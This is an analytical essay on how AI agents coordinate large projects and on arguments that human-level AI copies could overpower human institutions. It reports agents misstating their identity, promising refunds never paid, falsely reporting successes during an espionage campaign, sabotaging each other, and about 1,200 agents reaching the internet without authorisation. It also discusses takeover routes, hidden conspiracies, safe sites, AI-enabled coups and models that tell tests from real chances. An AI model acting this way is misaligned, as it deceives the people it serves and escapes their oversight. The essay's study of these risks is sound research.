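Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

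A rewrite like this has an unusually complete specification, because the new program should do whatever the old one did. The old program's test suite, a set of automatic checks on its behaviour, is also available. Test suites miss things, so it matters that people now use the new program. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) supports the claim, having found in his own copy of Claude Code a Bun version number that the project had not yet officially released.

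GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was longer and slower. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that the rewrite had more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

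Agents have also built familiar programs from scratch. At the software company Cursor, one swarm worked on a web browser. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) then compared how an older and a newer kind of swarm rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program. Better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Even here the agents had a clear target, since SQLite already exists and anyone can see how it behaves.

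### What an automatic check does for a project

An automatic check can stop small error rates from compounding. Suppose a project has *n* parts, and an agent gets each part right with probability *p* on each try. If a check rejects every wrong part, the agent can keep trying, and the expected number of tries is

*n*/*p*.

If *p* is 50%, the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof would take about 59,000 tries, which is expensive but feasible. Without a check, agents that got 99.99% of the theorems right would have only a 5% chance of getting all of them right. With a perfect check, unreliable agents can therefore still complete a large project, provided there is enough money for the repeated tries and no part that the agents always fail.

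Checking proofs in Lean also reduces the need for trust. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, a thousand other agents can use it without asking who wrote it or how careful they were. Human organisations spend a lot on inspectors and references to get a weaker assurance.

Even in mathematics, the check is not perfect, because Lean verifies only that a proof establishes a given statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what it should. This was easy for Fermat's theorem, which can be stated in one line. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a separate program confirmed that the line matched the version in Mathlib, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. Checking the statement is harder for the finite simple groups, because it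 depends on definitions of many families of groups, and a mistake in one definition would change the theorem's meaning.

Checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had run two independent checking programs on its own proof, which makes such a mistake much less likely there. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains which extra tests people should run on Lean code written by AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

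Work can pass every check and still be poor in ways that the checks don't measure. Anthropic concedes that its first Fermat proof is not in a form Mathlib would accept, and the second run showed that a proof one-seventh as long was possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly organised rush to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. Similarly, a hospital could pass every inspection even though its operating theatres are a long way from intensive care.

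### Shops, a town and a colony

In an early trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries wearing a blazer.

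A second phase used newer models with better record-keeping tools and added an AI chief executive. By December 2025 the weekly losses had largely stopped, but Anthropic attributed little of the improvement to the chief executive, which approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine over many months. In the original tests, in early 2025, the same model could make a good profit in one run and collapse in the next, after misreading a delivery date or forgetting what it had ordered. The collapses did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Later models were much steadier. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated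 year. The model also promised customers refunds that it never paid.

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a newer trial with a larger team and a vaguer goal. Fifty agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours in Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization". They could message one another and share files. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every nearby tree. They formed a hierarchy based on the order of names in the directory, so the first agent listed, Ada, became the leader. Ada wrote a plan and approved requests.

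The colony never thrived. The agents spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food with a ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators. They sent about 5,900 messages, or roughly one per agent every minute and a half. They could clearly form an organisation, but it mostly managed a shortage. This was a single run in a game, and three hours is a short time to build a civilisation. Still, the agents could not learn from their messages or permits whether their plan was good.

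*When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (Neely, 2026) describes another study, in which 100 agents ran the economy of a simulated town. The agents could use the economic tools well enough, but the town adjusted poorly when the researchers sharply increased demand from tourists. Businesses took in more money, but wages barely moved and very few menu prices changed. Wealth rankings did shift in longer simulations, so the economy could change, though slowly. Real employers also leave wages unchanged for long periods, so running the same simulation with people would help show how much of the slowness comes from the agents.

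### Operations against people who resist

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had, so the operators needed to check its results.

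A year later such attacks were common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" from September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The Centre described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. That suggests the agents were mostly finding victims who had left gaps in their defences, which is easier than beating an opponent who notices the attack and changes tactics.

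In those cases, the agents did what people wanted. In another incident in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation. This is a serious sign that a company can lose control of a large group of agents, at least for a time. It is weaker evidence about whether agents could run a large operation. They would have to keep computers and money for months, and agree on how to use them, while people tried to shut the agents down.

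### Whether coordination depends on automatic checks

Agents have done best where a computer could judge each part of the work. But those projects also tended to have a good plan from the start:

| Project | Where the overall plan came from | How anyone could tell that a part was right |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A published proof | Lean checked each theorem |
| Finite simple groups | Published proofs and a blueprint from Axiom | Lean checked each theorem |
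| Bun | The existing program | A test suite |
| Office shop | Mostly the agent | Sales and the bank balance, some time later |
| Minecraft colony | The leading agent | No agreed test |
| Espionage campaign | The human operators | People reviewed results at a few points |

So the table alone can't show whether the checks or the plans made the difference, but one case may help to separate them. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that the agents solved the problem in 88 hours. The article appeared before mathematicians outside the company had reviewed the proof. No earlier proof existed for the agents to follow. If theirs holds up, a large team can succeed without a known solution, at least on a problem where people can recognise a correct answer.

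An automatic check isn't enough by itself, either. Lean checked proofs just as strictly in Anthropic's early, failed attempts at Fermat's theorem as in the one that succeeded. The difference was that the agents now had a reliable shared record of what was finished and what came next. The office shop also did better once its manager had better records, even though nobody had found an automatic way to judge a pricing decision.

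The shop's bank balance was as objective a score as a proof checker's result, but it arrived late and combined the effects of hundreds of decisions, so a loss in March wouldn't show which order in January was the mistake. The important feature of Lean and of test suites is that they quickly check one small piece of work. If that is right, agents could run much of a hospital's detailed design, where software can calculate the load on a beam or find a pipe that runs through a duct. They would get much less help with choosing the site, because no quick check exists for that decision.

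A cleaner experiment would give two identical teams the same project and the same plan, but let only one see the results of the checks before the project ends. If the other team could not coordinate its work, that would be strong evidence that coordination depends on quick feedback. If it produced a well-organised project with more errors, the checks would matter mainly for quality.

### Which projects become public

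Companies choose which projects to write about. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that formalised Fermat's theorem, GitHub sells Copilot, and Cursor sells tools for programming with agents. These commercial interests don't make the results false, and outsiders can check the Lean proofs, but selective reporting makes the success rate very hard to estimate. If 20 teams each attempt a project with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the teams that fail will probably not report it.

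The Bun rewrite could easily have become one of the failed projects that go unreported. A Hacker News user, legerdemain, quoted Sumner as having written a few days earlier that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". Anthropic's account of the second Fermat run also describes failures, which are rarely reported. When the company put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

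Nine days after the finite simple groups project, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Two successes on this scale so close together are hard to attribute to luck, though both projects did the same kind of work, formalizing mathematics.

Selection bias matters less when the question is whether agents can do something at all, because one verified success shows that they can. For attacks, the bias works the other way, because spies don't publish their successful operations. The known cases therefore over-represent attacks that defenders noticed.

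### Abilities that these projects have not shown

None of the successful projects tested whether agents can choose a worthwhile goal. People decided that Fermat's theorem was worth formalising and that Bun should be written in Rust. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes the normal arrangement as people setting the strategy while Claude does the work. The results were poor where agents had more freedom to set a strategy, as in Minecraft.

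The projects were also short. The mathematical ones took less than a month, and the longest, GitHub's, took three and a half months with an engineer in charge. Agents do a lot of work in that time, so these were large operations when measured by labour. But a hospital director has to keep a plan coherent over four years as prices, staff and governments change, and running more agents would not shorten that period.

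Agents have had little responsibility for people or physical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which goes beyond software but is still far from directing a building site. Customers easily talked the AI agent managing the shop into discounts, and a contractor building a hospital would have much more to gain by trying the same. No agent in these cases recruited and kept a large human workforce, or won over an official who could refuse permission.

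People also supplied the computers, the money and the legal standing. They did so partly by choice, since hardly anyone would give an agent an empty site and a few hundred million dollars as an experiment. The absence of such a project is therefore only weak evidence that agents couldn't manage one.

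## The argument that human-level AI could overpower human institutions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI of roughly human ability could obtain its own computers and money and then defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means that everyone could end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence doing this, but Karnofsky thinks that sheer numbers would be enough. His argument has five steps:

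1. An AI becomes able to do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. The computers that trained it can run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies act together against people.
4. They obtain money, human allies and at least one site where nobody can switch them off.
5. From there they build up more force than people can bring against them.

Karnofsky assumes the third step without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the question of motive to other essays. He therefore draws a conclusion about what would happen if AIs tried, not about how likely they are to try.

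He compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers were cleverer than we are.

### How many copies there would be

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that can afford the training can afford many copies. If it spends as much computation on running copies for a year as it spent on training, then

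copies = training operations / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky uses 10<sup>30</sup> operations for training and 10<sup>14</sup> per second for each copy. The computation used for training could therefore run 317 million copies for a year (about 31.6 million seconds). That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google.

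Karnofsky took these numbers from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly from the human brain, and both choices increase the number of copies. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. His training run is about ten times as large as the report's central estimate of what a developer could afford in 2036, the year his example is set. Using both central estimates gives only 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky could reply that the report's central estimate of the training an AGI needs is much higher, which would mean more copies but a later date. Oddly, the formula implies that the harder AGI is to train, the more copies there will be when it arrives.

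Current training runs are much smaller than the one Karnofsky describes. The highest estimate from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

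| Basis for the estimate | Training operations | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million |
| Cotra's central estimates for 2036 | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 298,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | at most 32,000 |

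If the first AGI needed no more training than GPT-6 Astra, its population would be about 298,000, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That is more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but nobody would expect that many remote workers to defeat the world. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 10<sup>30</sup> operations in about five years. At 2021 prices, that run would cost roughly $10 trillion, a tenth of that year's world output, so computing would have to become much cheaper first.

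The count rises again if training takes less than a year, as it usually does. Machines that finished training in three months could run four times as many copies at once. The estimate of the computing power each copy needs may also be too high. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, needs 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. That is a fifth of Karnofsky's figure, and would raise the count from 298,000 copies to 1.5 million.

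Counting operations is a crude method because memory often limits how many copies a chip can run. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. *Counting AGIs* ignores the training run and divides all the computing power available for AGIs by the amount each one needs.

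Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make a similar calculation from the supply of memory for AI chips. They estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents, using today's best models, to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That takes only about 33 to 167 million agents, because agents can work all 168 hours of the week. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. So Karnofsky's 317 million is far too high for a single training run in 2026, but a reasonable order of magnitude for all the world's new AI chips.

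But those chips belong to many competing companies, and the agents in the estimate are today's models rather than AGIs. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) had already concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

A reader asked Karnofsky whether a company that had rented its servers and spent its whole budget on training would have any computing power left to run copies of its AI. He answered that a company able to raise money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. Buying the extra capacity may be harder than he expected, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. But heavy demand also gives companies a reason to run as many copies as they can. Karnofsky expects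 companies to create most of the AI population themselves, because it would be profitable.

### Whether a million fast copies are still "human-level"

David Udell reaches a similar conclusion in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*. He considers a world where larger training runs bring only slow improvement, so an AGI stays near human level for a long time. Udell argues that even this AGI would not be a fairly safe source of help for safety researchers. He supports this with a thought experiment about a colony of "ems", human minds emulated on computers. The ems would have identical values, could run fast and in large numbers, and could try out modifications on copies of themselves.

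Udell guesses that AGIs like this could kill everyone before they became superintelligent, if they took control of their own servers and got enough computing power to run many fast copies of themselves. He thinks running those copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor. If so, an escaped AGI could become dangerous by copying itself long before it could do so by improving itself.

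One commenter objected that Udell was no longer assuming human-level AI, because a perfectly coordinated system equal to all of humanity "is literally a superintelligence". The commenter added that the first AGIs might run fifty times slower than people for decades.

The objection about the label is fair on some definitions of superintelligence, but it barely weakens the argument. In both Udell's scenario and Karnofsky's, the same model becomes dangerous when it gets more chips, without anyone having to invent a cleverer AI first. The point about speed is more serious. At a fiftieth of human speed, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would do as much thinking as about 6 million people. Today's models produce text and code faster than people do, so a slow first generation now looks unlikely, although an AGI could still need much more computation per task than these models do.

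Udell also assumes that identical values would make the copies extraordinarily good at coordinating. In Anthropic's experiments, agents running on the same model sabotaged each other's work, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In Bostrom's account of an AI takeover, the AI relies on superior ability rather than numbers. It acquires the "superpowers" he lists, such as strategising and technology research, and uses them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also write about an AI far more capable than people.

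These works mainly argue that superintelligence would be enough for a takeover, which is compatible with Karnofsky's view, though writers sometimes cite them to show that a takeover would need it. Soares has suggested, in a passage that Udell quotes, that the first AGI might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own mind well enough to improve it. Udell reports Yudkowsky's opinion that brain emulations of human geniuses could "very likely" experiment on themselves until they reached runaway self-improvement. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI is safe, but both expect the AI to win with something people don't have, whether a new technology or a better mind.

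A human-level AI can't count on such a surprise. When the contest begins, both sides have minds of similar quality, but people also have the armies, factories, power stations and courts. The AI's copies win only if they can turn a large amount of thinking into physical and political power before people notice and respond. Most objections to Karnofsky's argument are about this step.

### Intelligence and power

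In a 2022 list of counterarguments to the standard case for AI risk, the researcher Katja Grace argues that humans owe their power to accumulated knowledge and to living among millions of people who trade and cooperate, rather than to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Somebody twice as clever as their neighbours can buy a little more of the same technology, but does not get technology twice as good. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project was still a long effort even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it.

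This is a good argument against the idea that one AI, slightly smarter than a person, could quickly outdo a whole society. It is much weaker against hundreds of millions of AIs, which would be a society themselves. Grace accepts that a group of AI systems could be more capable than a large number of people. She also guesses that AIs would be better than humans at coordinating and at learning from what humanity has written down.

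Another part of her case does apply to a large population. What people get from society depends on the role others allow them. AIs would probably receive no wages, since they would work without pay, and their owners would collect the proceeds. They could not vote or hold property, and most people would be wary of them. A hundred million AIs could therefore do an enormous amount of work without becoming powerful.

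The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power in a similar way. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it becomes. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over every task people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this human bottleneck and argues that people can oversee the whole process without supervising every task, as long as they have enough points of contact with it. He makes an exception for AI that improves itself in a closed loop, where that balance could break down.

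Karnofsky would reply that people will give AIs the power. He expects companies and governments to involve AIs in high-level decisions and let them operate robots and weapons, because those who do so will gain an advantage. Grace answers that an AI nobody can trust makes a poor employee. If a person with good AI tools does nearly as well as an autonomous AI, an employer will choose the person wherever trust matters. The outcome depends largely on the size of the performance gap and on whether employers learn of an AI's faults before they rely on it. A hospital might never let an AI agent sign contracts on its own if doing so saved only a week's work a year, but it would face much more pressure if its competitors' agents were building hospitals in half the time.

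### Laboratories, factories and human labour

James Fodor, another critic of takeover scenarios, doubts that more thinking would bring rapid scientific progress. He points out that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without an obvious acceleration in science or the economy. He concludes that progress depends on institutions, data and instruments at least as much as on the number of researchers. But the same figures could also mean that discoveries have become harder and the extra researchers have kept progress from slowing down, in which case hundreds of millions more researchers would help.

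His point about manufacturing is harder to answer. New weapons require materials, precise machinery, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production. If half of that time went on building and testing that extra copies could not speed up, Amdahl's formula implies that even an unlimited number of copies would have needed at least seven and a half years.

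A commenter replied that a sufficiently intelligent planner would need far fewer experiments, just as expert video-game players finish a game much faster than good ones. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it doesn't support Karnofsky's argument, which assumes AIs that plan about as well as people. The better reply is that peacetime procurement is slow for reasons that have little to do with physics. The Manhattan Project built several new industries in about three years, but it used the labour of hundreds of thousands of people, and the AI copies would have to find that labour.

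Human-level AIs would also depend on people to keep running. Chips fail and need replacing, and somebody has to keep the electricity on. An AI population that killed the people who do this work would soon stop running, unless it had robots to replace them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* models the early growth of the robot industry with ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers in charge. It leaves out robots that help to build more robots, because that effect would begin only once many capable robots were at work. Until then, AIs would have to get robots from factories run by humans.

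Perhaps the AIs could control human workers instead of replacing them. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, and many conquerors have lived off the labour of the people they conquered. Fodor thinks an AI would struggle to command so much obedience. Napoleon and Genghis Khan led by personal presence and a record of victories, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. An AI could work through a human front man, but it would then depend on his loyalty, and if it relied on bribes, a government could freeze its money.

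A commenter answered that many people have ruled through a figurehead, that humans can form strong attachments to AIs, and that models learn social skills from enormous numbers of conversations. These points make it plausible that an AI could win some followers, but they fall well short of showing that it could govern a country whose army was trying to stop it.

Dependence on human industry may only delay a takeover. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population that avoids hopeless revolts and waits until it can win. AIs could behave well for years while people built robots for ordinary commercial reasons. But better AI systems will probably arrive during a long wait. If it takes ten years to build enough robots and superintelligence arrives after three, human-level AI's ability to win will never be tested.

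### Safe sites and early warning

Karnofsky thinks that people's ability to turn off the computers would make an AI takeover harder, but he does not find it very reassuring. If people run AIs in huge numbers throughout the economy, he argues, the AIs can hide a conspiracy within their ordinary work, and people will be reluctant to shut down systems they depend on. If people are cautious and run only a few, a single escaped AI could copy itself onto the rest of the world's computers, which Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere".

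More cautious numbers don't remove the risk, but they do make the AI's task look harder, since an escaped AI would begin as one worker among eight billion people and have to grow without attracting attention. When demand for computing power exceeds supply, it would also have to outbid paying customers.

Karnofsky expects warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars, people move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance that others will join them. A reader pointed out that civil wars divide a population, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would therefore have reason to unite. The reader conceded that humanity often fails to cooperate even when it has good reasons to.

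Hundreds of millions of copies of one AI model might be able to keep a conspiracy secret, because if the model is disposed to keep quiet, almost every copy may do so. If 317 million members instead each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposing the conspiracy, there would be about 317 exposures. The copies' similarity also helps investigators, because what they learn from one copy probably applies to the rest, and they can test the model a million times before giving it any authority. The tests would mislead them if the model could tell a test from a real opportunity.

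Rivalry between governments could make safe sites easier for an AI to obtain. A country that feared losing an AI race might build hardened, secret data centres with their own electricity supply and put the military in charge, to protect its AI from foreign spies and missiles. These defences would also make the AI harder for anyone else to inspect or switch off, and the guards would mostly be watching for threats from outside.

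### Rival AIs and a balance of power

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs side with each other, so the outcome depends on their total strength compared with that of people, regardless of which company built them. He thinks this scenario is missed by the objection that AIs of similar ability, held by many companies and governments, might keep one another in check, much as countries' armies usually stop any one country from conquering the world.

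The disagreement is about whether AIs from different developers would have more in common with one another than with their owners. In reply to a reader, Karnofsky said he had no clear answer but thought it reasonably likely, since companies train their models in very similar ways. The reader suspected that even a small difference in goals could break up an alliance of powerful AIs. Conspiring AIs would also have to approach other companies' models without knowing which ones would report them. If even one widely used model reliably did so, recruiting would be very dangerous.

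Computing power is also too concentrated for a simple balance between countries. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If AI copies were distributed the same way, American data centres would run about seven for every one in China. Several companies hold the American share, so any balance would depend heavily on those companies staying separate and their models not cooperating.

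People might not benefit much even if the AIs did fight one another. A reader of Karnofsky's essay observed that human wars have sometimes been good for wild animals but have never put the animals in charge.

### A few people with many AI workers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could take over a country using AIs that obey them rather than rebel. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely culprits, and think that established democracies are at risk too.

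The argument in *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". A dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and any of them can refuse. Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If AIs that always obey replace 15 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the chance that all five obey is 59%, even though the president is no more popular or persuasive than before.

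Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely. Institutions could replace their staff with AIs loyal to the person at the top. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AIs that appear to serve everyone. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at skills such as strategy, persuasion or cyber offence.

A coup of this kind avoids several difficulties in Karnofsky's argument. The AIs need no goals of their own and have to agree only on whom to obey. A head of state already has money, buildings, legal authority and a reason to keep the electricity on. The advantage is smaller for someone outside government, such as a company's chief executive, who controls many computers but no army.

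It is less clear that human-level AI would be enough. Davidson and colleagues focus on systems that surpass top human experts in areas critical for seizing power. Replacing people's cooperation seems to require less, because an AI that takes over a clerk's job only has to be as good as the clerk. Overcoming those who still resist could require much more capable AI. Much government work happens at desks, so AIs could replace many officials long before robots could replace soldiers. An army that refused to join a coup could therefore still stop it.

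Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most advanced systems for more than one group. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't control everything. These measures would restore some of the people and organisations able to refuse. They are harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's worry, because spreading advanced AI more widely increases the number of AIs that might side with each other. Whether that matters depends on whether models from separate suppliers would cooperate.

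A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the two dangers also reinforce each other. Someone who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them with it, and can't easily have other people supervise the AIs. If the AIs had hidden goals of their own, the coup would give them the military and political access that the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would otherwise have to win.

### Whether the danger depends on an intelligence explosion

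In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is almost godlike. People argue about whether this is close and whether to slow AI development to prevent it. Smith is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion.

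Karnofsky's argument gives one reason to share that doubt. If human-level AIs could overpower human institutions through numbers alone, preventing an intelligence explosion would leave the danger largely in place, because the AI population would keep growing as fast as companies could install chips. Davidson and colleagues give another reason, since a leader who replaced reluctant officials with obedient AIs would not need those AIs to improve themselves.

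The objections to Karnofsky, however, suggest that for a takeover by AIs acting on their own, it matters a great deal whether they remain near human level for months or for decades. The AI copies in his scenario would have to get past slow factories, suspicious employers, rival AIs and people's control of the physical world. These obstacles would probably stop human-level AIs acting alone for as long as they depended on people for power and repairs. A superintelligence might find ways around them that nobody had thought of. How long AIs remain near human level matters much less for a coup led by people who already control a government.

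## How quickly AI crosses the range of human ability

If AI stayed near human level for decades, AIs that had to wait for robots or for people's trust would have more time to succeed. One argument for expecting AI to pass through the human range quickly is that human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds, so an AI that overtakes the weakest should soon overtake the best. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion of this argument, explains that the breadth of the human range determines how long people have between AI that affects the economy and AI that could threaten their existence.

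### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *My Childhood Role Model*. People usually picture a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky draws a much longer line and puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left-hand end. He places the last two close together because they have the same kind of brain, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences. Bostrom later adopted the comparison. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

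The essay is mostly about how much room there is above Einstein. To conclude that AI will pass through the human range quickly, we also have to assume that:

- mice, people and machines all have a place on one scale of intelligence;
- people occupy only a small part of that scale;
- a small difference in brain design means a small amount of work for AI developers;
- developers do not slow down when they reach the human range.

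The other assumptions make little sense without a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that even predictions of exponential growth in intelligence can depend on such a scale, because a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

Genewein and colleagues offer a candidate, the Legg–Hutter score. It adds up a system's performance on every task that a computer could in principle set, and gives simple tasks more weight:

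score = Σ 2<sup>−*K*</sup> × performance.

Here *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as an informal guide. It would rank any two systems, but a brilliant mathematician and a good shopkeeper might get the same score even if neither could do the other's job. So we can't tell from a single number when an AI will pass people at a particular job.

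AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* questions whether similar brains imply similar abilities. Runners' bodies are also built nearly alike, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. That is a wide range, though some of the difference must come from training.

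The variation in intelligence between people also doesn't show how hard intelligence is to improve. New harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. These mutations can lower intelligence, much as breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, so people would differ in intelligence whether better brains were easy or hard to design.

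### Records from games and image recognition

Past AI progress is better evidence than brain anatomy of how quickly AI crosses the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives dates for chess, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives them for Go. AI Impacts (2020) reports a much faster crossing on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

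| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Above the best human player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

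Chess programs improved at roughly the same pace before and after they passed the best humans. Their ratings rose from about 800 points, a beginner's level, in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by 2020, an average of 47. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, so the human range covers three-quarters of the distance between a beginner and the best program of 2020. The earliest ratings are rough guesses, but even a large error in them would not make the human range a small part of that distance.

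The same progress can look sudden or gradual depending on where you start measuring. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took 20 years to go from losing to children, even when the children gave them a large head start, to being better than anyone in the world. They took only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol. A professional player would have had very little warning, and the same could be true of anyone who relies on being better than AI at strategy or persuasion.

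Faster growth in computing may also shorten the crossing, even if the human range is wide. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues, which comes to about 400 million-fold over the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, and at that rate an equal increase would take less than nine years. But the 400 million-fold figure leaves out the better algorithms and bigger budgets that also helped chess programs, so nine years is probably too low for a range as wide as the one in chess.

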